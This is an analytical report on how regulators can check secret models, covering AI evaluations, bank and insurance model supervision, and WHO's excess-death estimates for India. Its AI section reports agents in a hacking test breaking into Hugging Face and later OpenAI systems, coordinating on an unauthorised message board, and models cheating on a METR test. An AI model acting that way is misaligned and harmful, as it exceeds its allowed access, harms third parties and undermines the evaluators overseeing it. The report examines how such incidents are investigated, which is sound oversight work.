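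Few people could check the FrontierMath test independently. OpenAI, one of the companies the test was supposed to measure, commissioned the 300 problems at its core and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch cannot share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. The secrecy therefore restricted independent reviewers more than it restricted OpenAI, which could see the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. It has now published 12 of the remaining 338 problems, and a regulator without special permission can check only those 12.

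Public tests also contain many errors. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 tasks from BIRD, a test of whether models can turn questions in everyday language into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 of the tasks, or 34%. Outsiders could find these errors because BIRD is public, but nobody was required to fix them. BIRD's maintainers later changed 21 of the faulty tasks and left the other 47 as they were.

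These errors usually make models look worse than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics tests, which found faulty questions or answers in all six and serious grading problems in two. Given four attempts at each corrected question, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% in every test. A score that is too low is a much bigger problem for an official who treats it as evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous than for a company advertising its model.

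An evaluator can check a test for errors while keeping the questions secret. Stump and colleagues compared their answer key with the models' solutions and asked the question writers to recheck anything that seemed wrong. During the later rounds of testing, the writers corrected four answers, three of them to the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. An evaluator with a secret test can do the same and publish how many errors it found. It could also show the questions in confidence to a few experts whom no developer has chosen. A regulator who cannot read the questions can ask who has checked them recently and how many they had to change.

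### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even an evaluation with sound questions and clear scoring applies only to the version the evaluator tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether outsiders could connect published safety evaluations to the models that customers use. They studied nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They relied on public documents, archived web pages, terms of service and ordinary customer access, which is roughly what an official without special powers would have.

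All nine companies gave their models dated or numbered names, and seven published safety measurements. To connect a measurement to a product, an outsider needs the exact name of the tested version and a way to confirm that it is the one answering. Only Anthropic named an exact version that customers could use, and none of the nine companies let outsiders confirm which version was answering. Some of Anthropic's results on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report danger, but some of the numbers therefore do not describe the product.

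OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers who connect their software to GPT-5 can choose a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not match the tested models to any dated version. A name can also mislead if it stays the same when the model is updated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

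Companies can also change how a product behaves without changing the model, by rewriting its standing instructions, adding a filter or sending some requests to a different model. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service for software developers does not, so one service might answer a request that the other refuses.

An official could rerun the published test on the current product. A large difference in results would suggest that something had changed, although a small one could be due to chance. But the terms of service at six of the nine companies might prohibit this. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, and the other five restrict use for competing products in terms that could plausibly cover benchmarking. A regulator or university has a good argument that it isn't a competitor, but it may not want to dispute the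 point with a company's lawyers. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders could not rule out that a company had tested one model and sold another, though they did not find that any company had done so. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind it.

The technology to check whether a model has changed since it was tested already exists. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a string of characters that changes if the underlying files change. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and compare it later. For a closed model such as GPT-5, a regulator would also need someone they trust to confirm that the hash belongs to the system answering customers, and that the filters and instructions around it are the same as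 in the test.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

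METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked METR to add the question about the test. The scope excluded several matters a regulator would care about, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, so the researchers did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

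The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days, and the extra visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way cannot show how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the researchers pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts (some of which they already had) from agents that had used an unauthorised message board. With these, the researchers estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack.

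To read every transcript in six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read more than 70 a day. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The researchers therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR describes as often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. The researchers could not question the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own staff.

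OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This statement is more useful than an unexplained redaction, but readers still have to take METR's word for what was important. METR also acknowledged that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing.

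OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, and for providing more data when they asked. But the outside investigation was much narrower than METR thought such incidents required. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for independent researchers to trace the causes of misbehaviour back to training and assess the developer's remedies, which could take weeks or months. The incident also did not trigger a mandatory report under California's frontier AI law. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines reportable incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

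### What reporting standards would add

Researchers have proposed checklists so that readers do not depend on how much an evaluator chooses to disclose. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. The criteria cover an example question and answer, the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the tools and prompts, the margin of error and a comparison with human performance. They also cover what result would have changed the developer's conclusion and how much time staff had to interpret the results before release.

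A developer may leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. STREAM then asks the developer to show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise, because a named outsider has read the withheld details.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on its most fully reported test, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google's. Seven criteria were not met even partly by any of the reports. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and the reports came out before it existed, so the results are more useful as a list of missing information than as a judgment of the companies. Most of the gaps look easy to fill, since for many criteria at least one company had already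 published something suitable.

McCaslin and colleagues are clear that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A STREAM report should describe quality control. For FrontierMath, Epoch could have truthfully described its expert reviewers and the second check that found errors in 1 in 20 problems, and readers would have been wrongly reassured. STREAM would have been more helpful with GPT-5.6 Sol, because a report should also include the scoring method and results under alternative conditions. The current version of STREAM does not cover software tests, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. A report should also identify the exact model version tested, but it does not have to prove that customers are using the same one.

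Audit cards describe the circumstances of an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends reporting who the auditors were, what access, time, money and computing power they had, what conflicts of interest they faced and whether anyone independent reviewed their methods. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident already contains much of this information, so outsiders can judge how limited the investigation was. *Audit Cards* does not specify who should receive the cards. An official can learn from a card that the investigators had six days and could not question the main model, but the card does not entitle her to require a longer investigation.

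## What do bank and insurance supervisors accept instead of inspection?

Bank and insurance supervisors have dealt with secret models for much longer than AI regulators. A bank may buy a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and an insurer may buy one that simulates storms or fires, but the seller usually keeps part of the model secret. The two industries use different substitutes for inspection, mainly because banks get new evidence to test their models against every day, while disasters are too rare to provide it as often.

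### How US banks check the models they buy

From 2011 until April 2026, American banks followed *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies expected banks to check vendors' models themselves and did not ask vendors to open their models to the government.

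The bank was supposed to get the vendor's evidence of how the model was designed, test results showing that it worked, and a clear account of its limitations. The bank then had to validate its own use of the product. The agencies knew that vendors often withhold their code and accepted that a bank "may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking".

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and watching its output. Without reading any code, a bank that has bought a model of mortgage defaults can raise the assumed unemployment rate from 5% to 6% and see how the predicted defaults change. If they fall, or triple, something is probably wrong. Benchmarking means comparing the model with another one, such as a rival vendor's. A mismatch does not show which model is wrong, and the agencies warned that a close match could give a bank false comfort.

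The bank also had to compare the vendor's predictions with what its own borrowers later did, which combines outcome testing with local validation. The people who did the checking were supposed to have no stake in the result. The agencies rightly noted that people who use a model are less likely to challenge it when its output benefits them. For example, a loan officer who earns a bonus on every loan has little reason to complain that a model approves too many.

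On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance with a much shorter document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. In the two-paragraph section on vendors, the agencies concede that banks "may not receive from the vendor the underlying code, data, or methodology" but say that "the principles of model risk management remain applicable."

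| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | Banks should require design evidence, test results and stated limitations | Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, data and performance |
| If the code is secret | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | The same principles apply, but the vendor section names no particular substitute |
| Checking against outcomes | Yes, using the bank's own results | Yes |
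| If the vendor closes or withdraws the model | Have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
| Who validates | People with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than organizational structure |

The new guidance is also explicitly non-binding. Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote lets supervisors act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The FDIC words this slightly differently in its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

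The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports complaints that supervisors had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially to community banks. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. The higher threshold makes sense for a small bank with a few simple models. But the new guidance probably weakens a large bank's position with vendors, because the bank can no longer tell a reluctant vendor that its supervisor expects to see test results, only that providing them would be good practice.

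The 2026 guidance covers other kinds of AI but not generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise loan applications therefore has to rely on its general risk controls. In its *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out many of the questions themselves until the agencies provide more guidance. Detailed rules might have gone out of date quickly, but without them banks have the least specific guidance for the models that are hardest to explain.

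### Counting bad days

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses a test for banks that want to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses with their own models. The test does not require anyone to look inside the model. Every day, the bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, which is roughly one year.

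The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceptions. The supervisor then sets each bank's capital requirement by applying a multiplier to the bank's own risk figures, and the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions. If days are independent, the formula for Mythos's ten attempts at a simulated attack also works here, with 250 days instead of ten attempts and *p* as the true chance of an exception on any day. The last two columns below give the results for an accurate model and for one that produces exceptions twice as often as it should.

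| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance if *p* = 1% | Chance if *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

The supervisor treats five exceptions as suspicious but inconclusive, because an accurate model will produce at least that many about one year in nine. It still raises the capital requirement. Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA, encourages banks in the amber zone to present more information about their models before it acts, according to its *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*. An accurate model would produce ten or more exceptions only about once in 4,000 years, so at ten the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or bans the model.

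The Basel Committee also made the test fairly hard to manipulate. If a bank cannot produce a day's loss or estimate, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by losing the data. The bank must count exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions, and the higher count applies. In a separate chapter, the committee explains that actual results can reveal trading risks that the model misses even when the bank calculates honestly.

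The test still has serious weaknesses. A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for a year. The test also treats a loss $1 above the estimate the same as a loss that ruins the bank. And the multiplier alone is too small to deter a dishonest bank. A bank that understated all its risk figures by 40% and landed in the red zone would still face a lower capital requirement than an honest bank in the green zone (0.6 × 2.00 = 1.2, compared with 1.5). The supervisor therefore also needs the power to ban the model.

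### Why the test fails for rare disasters

An insurer's one-in-100-year loss is also a 99% estimate, but for a year instead of a day, so collecting 250 observations would take 250 years. As the Texas hurricane example showed, 58 years without such a loss is weak evidence that a model is right.

A single disaster is weak evidence that a catastrophe model is wrong. Suppose a regulator watches a model over a 30-year career. If the model's one-in-100-year loss figure is exactly right, there is a 26% chance of at least one loss above it in that time. If the real annual chance of such a loss is 2%, there is a 45% chance. She can't reasonably ban the model because of one such loss. To detect the difference between 1% and 2% four times out of five, while wrongly rejecting an accurate model no more than 5% of the time, she would need about 900 years of data, and the climate and the buildings on the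 coast would change many times in that period.

The Federal Reserve and OCC recognised a milder version of this problem in 2011. They advised banks with long-range models to look for early warnings over shorter periods, and to make sure senior managers knew when there was too little data for a proper test. (The agencies dropped the advice on early warnings in 2026.) A regulator can do something similar with a hurricane model by testing its parts. Moderate storms hit land often enough to check the model's predictions of how often they occur and how much damage a given wind speed causes. But data are much scarcer for the extreme storms that cause a one-in-100-year loss.

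Simulation can make faulty assumptions harder to notice. Verisk, a modelling company, produces catalogues of up to 100,000 simulated years of wildfires, according to the fire engineer Nate Wittasek in *The First PRID*. A one-in-100-year loss would appear about 1,000 times in a catalogue that long, so the estimate looks very precise. The extra years reduce random error, but they all use the same assumptions about how fires spread and houses burn. If those assumptions are wrong, simulating another 100,000 years will repeat the error, so someone has to examine the assumptions themselves.

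### Florida's closed sessions

Florida created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology for this purpose in 1995. Modelling companies were understandably afraid to show it their work. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019) explains that a competitor with all of a model's internal information could copy it, and the model would then lose all its value.

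Florida's open-government laws made the problem worse, because the commission at first had no way to keep documents or meetings secret. It questioned companies in public about the parts of their models that were not secret. It hired a "professional team" of experts to examine the rest by visiting the companies, and the team reported in an open hearing on whether each model met the commission's standards. The commissioners therefore voted on models whose secret parts only their experts had seen. In 2005 the legislature exempted the companies' trade secrets from the open-government laws so that the commissioners could see them too.

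The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Structure* (2025) describes the current procedure. The professional team still examines the model at the company's offices. Commissioners can come along with permission, and can question the company in separate meetings. The company then presents its trade secrets to the commission in a closed session, where nobody may keep a phone or laptop unless it is needed to run the meeting. Members of the professional team attend to confirm that the presentation matches what they saw on site. At the end, everyone hands their notes to the company. The commission then votes on the model in public.

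The commission's 12 members include the state's insurance consumer advocate, an actuary from the insurance regulator, an actuary from a private insurer, and university experts in finance, statistics, computer systems, meteorology and structural engineering. The commission acknowledges that people with this expertise are bound to have some general conflicts of interest. It stops a member from voting only if the member, or someone close to them, could directly gain or lose money from the decision.

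Section 627.0628 of the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) requires insurers to use methods and models that the commission has accepted, without adjusting them, when they calculate hurricane losses for a rate filing. An insurer therefore can't change an assumption to justify a higher premium, though it may still be able to choose whichever accepted model gives the highest losses. The state's insurance regulator still has to review the premium, even when the model has been accepted.

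The public has to trust the commission about what happens in the closed session. State law requires a recording but exempts it from public disclosure, so a homeowner who thinks the commission overlooked a bad assumption has no way to check. But people with relevant expertise, including a consumer representative, have at least had a chance to look. The Texas commissioner's order on coastal insurance mentions considerably less scrutiny than this.

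### Florida's public model

The state also paid for a public hurricane model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. The main argument for a public model is that it gives officials an estimate that doesn't come from a company whose customers are insurers. Insurers pay modellers much as companies pay the credit-rating agencies that rate them, so a regulator has reason to want a second opinion.

Suppose a vendor's model predicts average hurricane losses of $1,000 a year for a group of houses, while the public model predicts $600. The regulator still doesn't know which is right, but without the public model she might not have known that the vendor's estimate was surprising. She can now ask whether the $400 difference comes from the storms, the damage to buildings or the insurance terms, and her own staff can rerun the public model with different assumptions to narrow this down.

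The public model had to pass the same review as the private ones, which was sensible because public ownership does not make a model accurate. The commission approved it on 17 August 2007, according to the law firm Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds Meetings* (2007). Two years later, the commission reviewed it again alongside models from three private companies, according to the firm's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*.

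Outsiders could read every equation in a public hurricane model and still be unable to reproduce all of its numbers, because some of the data behind them may be secret. A public modeller needs information such as insurers' records of their hurricane losses and the properties they insured to estimate how much damage a storm will do. The Florida Senate's *Senate Bill sb1478c2*, the 2005 legislation to protect modellers' trade secrets, also provided for keeping individual insurers' records of this kind secret.

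### California's wildfire reviews

California let insurers use catastrophe models to set wildfire rates only after it adopted new rules in December 2024. Insurers wanted this because the models can account for growing fire risk before it appears in past claims. In return, an insurer that uses the new rules must meet a target for covering homes in high-risk areas or commit to selling more policies there. The California Department of Insurance (2025) said that every other state already allowed the models but none required this commitment.

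Verisk's wildfire model was the first to complete the state's review. Kara Voss, Model Advisor at the California Department of Insurance, led the work and described it in the department's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025). She read confidential documents on the model's methods and held 13 sessions with Verisk and outside participants. The sessions covered each component of the model, from how fires start and spread to how insured losses are calculated. Voss also gave Verisk her own input data and instructions to see how the results changed with the vegetation, the building and the terms of the policy. American bank supervisors recommended this kind of sensitivity analysis in 2011, but here a regulator chose the tests.

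The review determines what information about the model an insurer must file when it uses the model in a rate application. That information becomes public only when an insurer submits a complete application. The decision lasts four years, unless the model changes substantively. As Wittasek points out, it does not approve any rate, and the insurer still has to justify the premium it wants.

Voss issued her decision in July 2025. The California Department of Insurance has since completed reviews of models from Moody's and Karen Clark & Company and begun reviewing one from Cotality, according to its *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*.

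### The objection from consumer groups

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took part in the Verisk review but remains strongly opposed to the policy. Its executive director, Carmen Balber, blamed the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, for letting insurers raise premiums with "black box" models in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes* (2026). The basic objection is that homeowners have to pay premiums that depend on a model they can't fully inspect.

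Balber's main evidence is that ten insurers had requested or secured $571 million in rate increases under the new rules but had committed to selling only 12,189 new policies, or about $47,000 in increases per policy. The group's actuary, Ben Armstrong, took these figures from public filings. He told CalMatters that the analysis was "not an exact science" because the filings record promises rather than sales and some have no clear timetable (*Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, 2026).

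The $47,000 figure is somewhat unfair, because the increases also help pay for existing customers' fire risk, and the new rules let insurers include the cost of reinsurance. But only five of the ten insurers had promised to sell more policies. Some of the others said they already covered enough homes in high-risk areas. This is a reasonable complaint about the bargain California made, but it isn't much evidence about whether the models are accurate.

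The California Department of Insurance called a consumer watchdog group's numbers "incomplete and premature" and said it would publish its own. Deputy commissioner Michael Soller replied that insurers were committing to stay and grow in California, according to KALW's *Consumer watchdog says strategy to insure more residents in wildfire areas has* (2026). The department responds to concerns about secrecy by pointing to its review. Its *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025) describes the department's rules as "focused, transparent, and efficient".

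The modellers give a similar answer. Verisk points out that consumer advocates took part in its review and that there was a public webinar. Rob Newbold, who runs the Verisk division behind the model, said the model reflected decades of scientific and engineering work, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California approves first wildfire catastrophe model* (2025). He may be right, but a webinar doesn't give homeowners a way to check his claim.

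California's system is more open than Florida's on paper because the required information eventually becomes public, but using that information takes time, money and a legal right to do so. The Model Advisor ruled that Consumer Watchdog could seek compensation for joining the Verisk review only after a later rate application that relied on the review was resolved. Wittasek gives the example of a lawyer who puts $200,000 of work into a review and then waits two years to be paid, or is never paid. For the later Cotality review, the department's page lists two outside participants, an insurance services firm and a local fire-safety group, but not Consumer Watchdog. Its absence is consistent with the cost deterring advocates, though there could be other reasons.

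Lara has also made it harder for the public to challenge rate applications. According to Consumer Watchdog (2026), rules he issued in April 2026 prevent consumer challenges to increases below 7%. An insurer could therefore raise its premiums by 22% in total by asking for 6.9% three times. In October, *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* (Balber, 2026) criticized further rules that created an alternative way to review and approve rates.

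Consumer Watchdog says Lara approved 97% of the increases insurers asked for when nobody challenged them, compared with 62% in home insurance cases where the group took part. The gap probably overstates the group's influence, since advocates have reason to challenge the weakest applications. Consumer Watchdog also has a financial interest, because insurers must pay its reasonable expenses when it makes a substantial contribution. Still, California justifies keeping its model reviews secret by promising disclosure later, and limiting challenges at that later stage makes the disclosure less useful.

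### What would work for AI evaluations

The 2011 bank guidance would be a decent starting point for a government department or company buying an AI system. The buyer can demand test results and known limitations, try the system on its own work, and plan for losing access. Planning for lost access looks sensible after Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of an export control directive. But the guidance relies on the buyer to protect itself. A bank has a reason to check its credit model because it loses its own money if the model is bad. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

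Regulators could adapt the Basel test to check AI evaluators without reading their questions. Before each test, an evaluator could publish a range expected to contain the model's score nine times out of ten. In 20 tests, about two scores should fall outside their ranges. Five or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time if the ranges were sound, so a regulator could decide in advance to investigate at that point. This would work for scores and other results that arrive often, but not for estimates of catastrophic misuse, because such events, like hurricane losses, are too rare. Misuse is also harder to observe than a bank's losses, which appear in its accounts every day, because victims may never learn that an attacker used AI. Developers also replace their models long before anyone could collect a useful record.

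The Basel Committee treats a day with missing data as an exception, which counts against the bank. A regulator who applied the same principle to tests for dangerous capabilities would count a doubtful attempt as a success, because the developer benefits if the model looks less capable. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, that would have meant counting attempts that involved cheating as successes and using the resulting time horizon of more than 270 hours, which METR did not consider robust. The regulator would miss fewer dangerous models but raise many more false alarms.

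Florida's closed sessions could carry over to AI more directly. A standing panel could read confidential test questions, check how the evaluator scored the answers and then vote in public on whether the test was sound. The same precautions would protect commercial secrets and details that might help someone build a weapon. However, the panel would have to concentrate on the test rather than the model, because nobody can tell from a frontier model's weights whether it can break into a bank's computers, whereas a structural engineer can judge a formula that turns wind speed into roof damage.

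An AI panel like Florida's would also need to work faster and have some power over developers. The commission revises its hurricane standards every two years, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart. Modellers submit to the Florida review because insurers there must use accepted models. AISI has no similar power over AI companies, which give it access voluntarily and left it out in September 2026.

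California's most useful idea for AI is that each review covers one version of a model and stops being valid when the model changes substantively. This would solve part of the problem Abraham and Bucknall found, that outsiders could not match safety results to the products on sale. A four-year limit would be far too long for AI, and the regulator would need to decide which updates were substantive. Publishing the details once a product is in use would work for some trade secrets, but instructions for making a pathogen would be just as dangerous four years later.

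A public alternative to a frontier model would cost far more than a public hurricane model. It is much more realistic for a public body to build an alternative to the developer's tests, and AISI's simulated corporate network is already an example. Florida can publish its hurricane model without making it less accurate, but a public body would have to keep at least some of its AI test secret, because models could learn from what it published.

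## Why do governments dispute outside health estimates?

Health ministries often have to judge models of their own performance, whereas bank and insurance supervisors mostly judge models of other people's losses. An outside estimate of pandemic deaths may suggest that the government missed most of them, and the government may also hold the records that would show whether the estimate is right. India was in this position in May 2022, when the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that about 4.7 million more people had died there in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times. India had reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths and rejected the estimate.

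### How to estimate deaths that nobody recorded

Counting COVID-19 deaths directly requires a test, or a doctor who recognises the disease, and many people died without either. Statisticians therefore often estimate excess deaths instead. Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, explain the method behind WHO's figures. For each country and month, they calculate

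δ = Y − E,

where *Y* is the number of deaths from every cause and *E* is the number expected without a pandemic. If 12,000 people die in a month when 10,000 deaths would have been normal, the excess is 2,000. This includes people who died of something else because the hospitals were full. It also subtracts deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as road accidents, so it isn't the same as the number of people the virus killed.

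Nobody can observe *E*, the number of deaths that would have occurred without the pandemic. Knutson and colleagues usually estimated it by fitting a curve to deaths from 2015 to 2019 and extending it through 2021. The choice of curve can matter a lot, even in a country with excellent records. Their standard method gave Germany 195,000 excess deaths. WHO had scaled up the German counts for 2016 to 2018 because they seemed incomplete. This made deaths appear to dip in 2019, and the curve continued the dip into the pandemic. With the original counts and a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000.

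In many countries *Y* is missing too. WHO estimated that six in ten deaths worldwide went unregistered before the pandemic (Chappell 2022, NPR). For 2020 and 2021, WHO had at least some usable data from 52 of 53 countries in its European region but only 6 of 47 in its African region.

For countries with no data, WHO's team borrowed from the others. They multiplied expected deaths by a factor θ, which they predicted with an equation of the form

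log θ = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The *x* values describe the country, including its reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that were positive, the temperature, the strictness of its containment measures and its earlier rates of diabetes and heart disease. The team estimated α and the β values mainly from countries with good records. If the equation gives θ = 1.2 for a country with 10,000 expected deaths, the model predicts 12,000 deaths, an excess of 2,000.

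To test this, the team removed each country with data in turn and predicted its deaths from the rest. The predicted totals were typically off by about 10%, and the 95% intervals contained the real figure 91.6% of the time. That is decent accuracy for total deaths, but the same error is much more serious for excess deaths. In the example above, a 10% error in the total is 1,200 deaths, so the estimated excess could be 800 or 3,200 instead of 2,000. The test also covers only countries that have data, and Knutson and colleagues advise "extreme caution" about their African estimates.

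### How WHO reached 4.7 million

India was an intermediate case. Its government did not give WHO national monthly totals, but WHO had figures for up to 17 of the country's 36 states and union territories, depending on the month. Some came from the states' own reports and registration systems, and others from journalists' right-to-information requests.

WHO's team scaled these figures up using each state's usual share of national deaths. Suppose the states with data normally account for 60% of deaths and record 600,000 in a month. The national estimate is 600,000 / 0.6, or 1 million. If 800,000 deaths would have been normal, the excess is 200,000.

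This works only if each state's share of national deaths stays about the same during the pandemic. If COVID-19 hit the states with data harder than the rest, and they accounted for 65% of deaths, the true national total would be about 923,000 and the excess about 123,000. An error of five percentage points in the share would have inflated the excess by more than 60%. The shares were fairly stable before 2020, but Knutson and colleagues concede that they could not check whether this continued. For the last three months of 2021, they had figures only from Tamil Nadu, and those looked too high, so they projected those months from the earlier ones.

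The result was 4.7 million excess deaths, with a 95% interval from 3.31 million to 6.48 million. According to The Quint's *Crunching the Numbers*, about 2.3 million of these deaths occurred in April and May 2021, when the Delta variant swept through the country.

### India's objections and WHO's replies

India started objecting well before WHO published its estimates. In February 2022 its National Statistical Office (2022) passed on the health ministry's view that WHO's work lacked scientific rigour, and advised WHO not to release its figures for 2020 until it had dealt with the concerns of India and other countries. The ministry counted ten formal communications with WHO between November 2021 and May 2022, as well as many online meetings.

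The ministry mainly objected that WHO did not need a model, because India already had a legal system for registering deaths. The Press Information Bureau's *Excess Mortality Estimates by WHO*, a statement of 5 May 2022, complained that WHO had "conveniently" ignored the official data. But India had published its 2020 figures less than 48 hours before WHO's release. Samira Asma, who headed WHO's data division, said that her staff had not yet had time to compare the figures, and that the figures covered only one of the two years in WHO's estimates. The government had earlier offered WHO monthly figures but did not supply them, according to documents described in IndiaSpend's *India's Objections To WHO COVID-19 Mortality Estimates Are Misleading, Experts Say*.

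India also resented being placed in Tier II, the group of countries for which WHO used a model, while Iraq was in Tier I. WHO's director of data and analytics, Steve MacFeely, replied that the tiers reflected a country's willingness to share data as well as the quality of the data. That explains India's place better than Iraq's, because Knutson and colleagues had less than three years of historical data for Iraq. India therefore had some reason to wonder how strict the standard was.

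The ministry said that using state figures from websites and the media was "statistically unsound". But the journalists had copied those figures from the government's own registration systems. Chinmay Tumbe, a historian who has studied India's pandemic deaths, found that the journalists' 2020 data showed the same trends as the official release.

Several of India's objections concerned the equation for countries without data. India argued that test positivity and containment varied too much within the country for a single national value, that WHO had not justified its assumption about temperature, and that a "one size fits all" model might suit Tunisia but not a country of 1.3 billion people. These would be serious criticisms of an estimate based on that equation, but Jon Wakefield, the statistician who led the modelling for India, replied that the 4.7 million figure was not, and the published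 method supports him.

An earlier statement helps explain India's confusion. On 16 April the ministry said WHO's model gave two very different results for India, one using data from Tier I countries and the other using data from Indian states, according to The News Minute's *India questions WHO's methodology to estimate COVID-19 mortalities*. WHO had evidently tried both approaches, and the ministry, having seen both results, could reasonably ask why they differed.

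The ministry's objection to WHO's baseline was weaker. WHO took India's expected deaths from its own Global Health Estimates for 2019, which the ministry dismissed as one estimate built on another. Prabhat Jha, an epidemiologist who advised WHO, pointed out that India's own survey for 2019 showed fewer deaths. Using that survey would have lowered expected deaths and so raised the excess.

India also complained that WHO had inferred the ages and sexes of the dead from patterns in Costa Rica, Israel, Paraguay and Tunisia. This might well have distorted the breakdown by age and sex, but WHO's team did not use that breakdown to estimate the total.

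### Objections to secrecy and objections to the number

Officials who object to secrecy should be able to name the document or test that would satisfy them. Some of India's complaints meet this standard. In April 2022 India's health ministry said WHO had not shared its confidence intervals or explained in detail why it had chosen its combination of variables. The ministry also asked WHO to run the model on every Tier I country and share the results.

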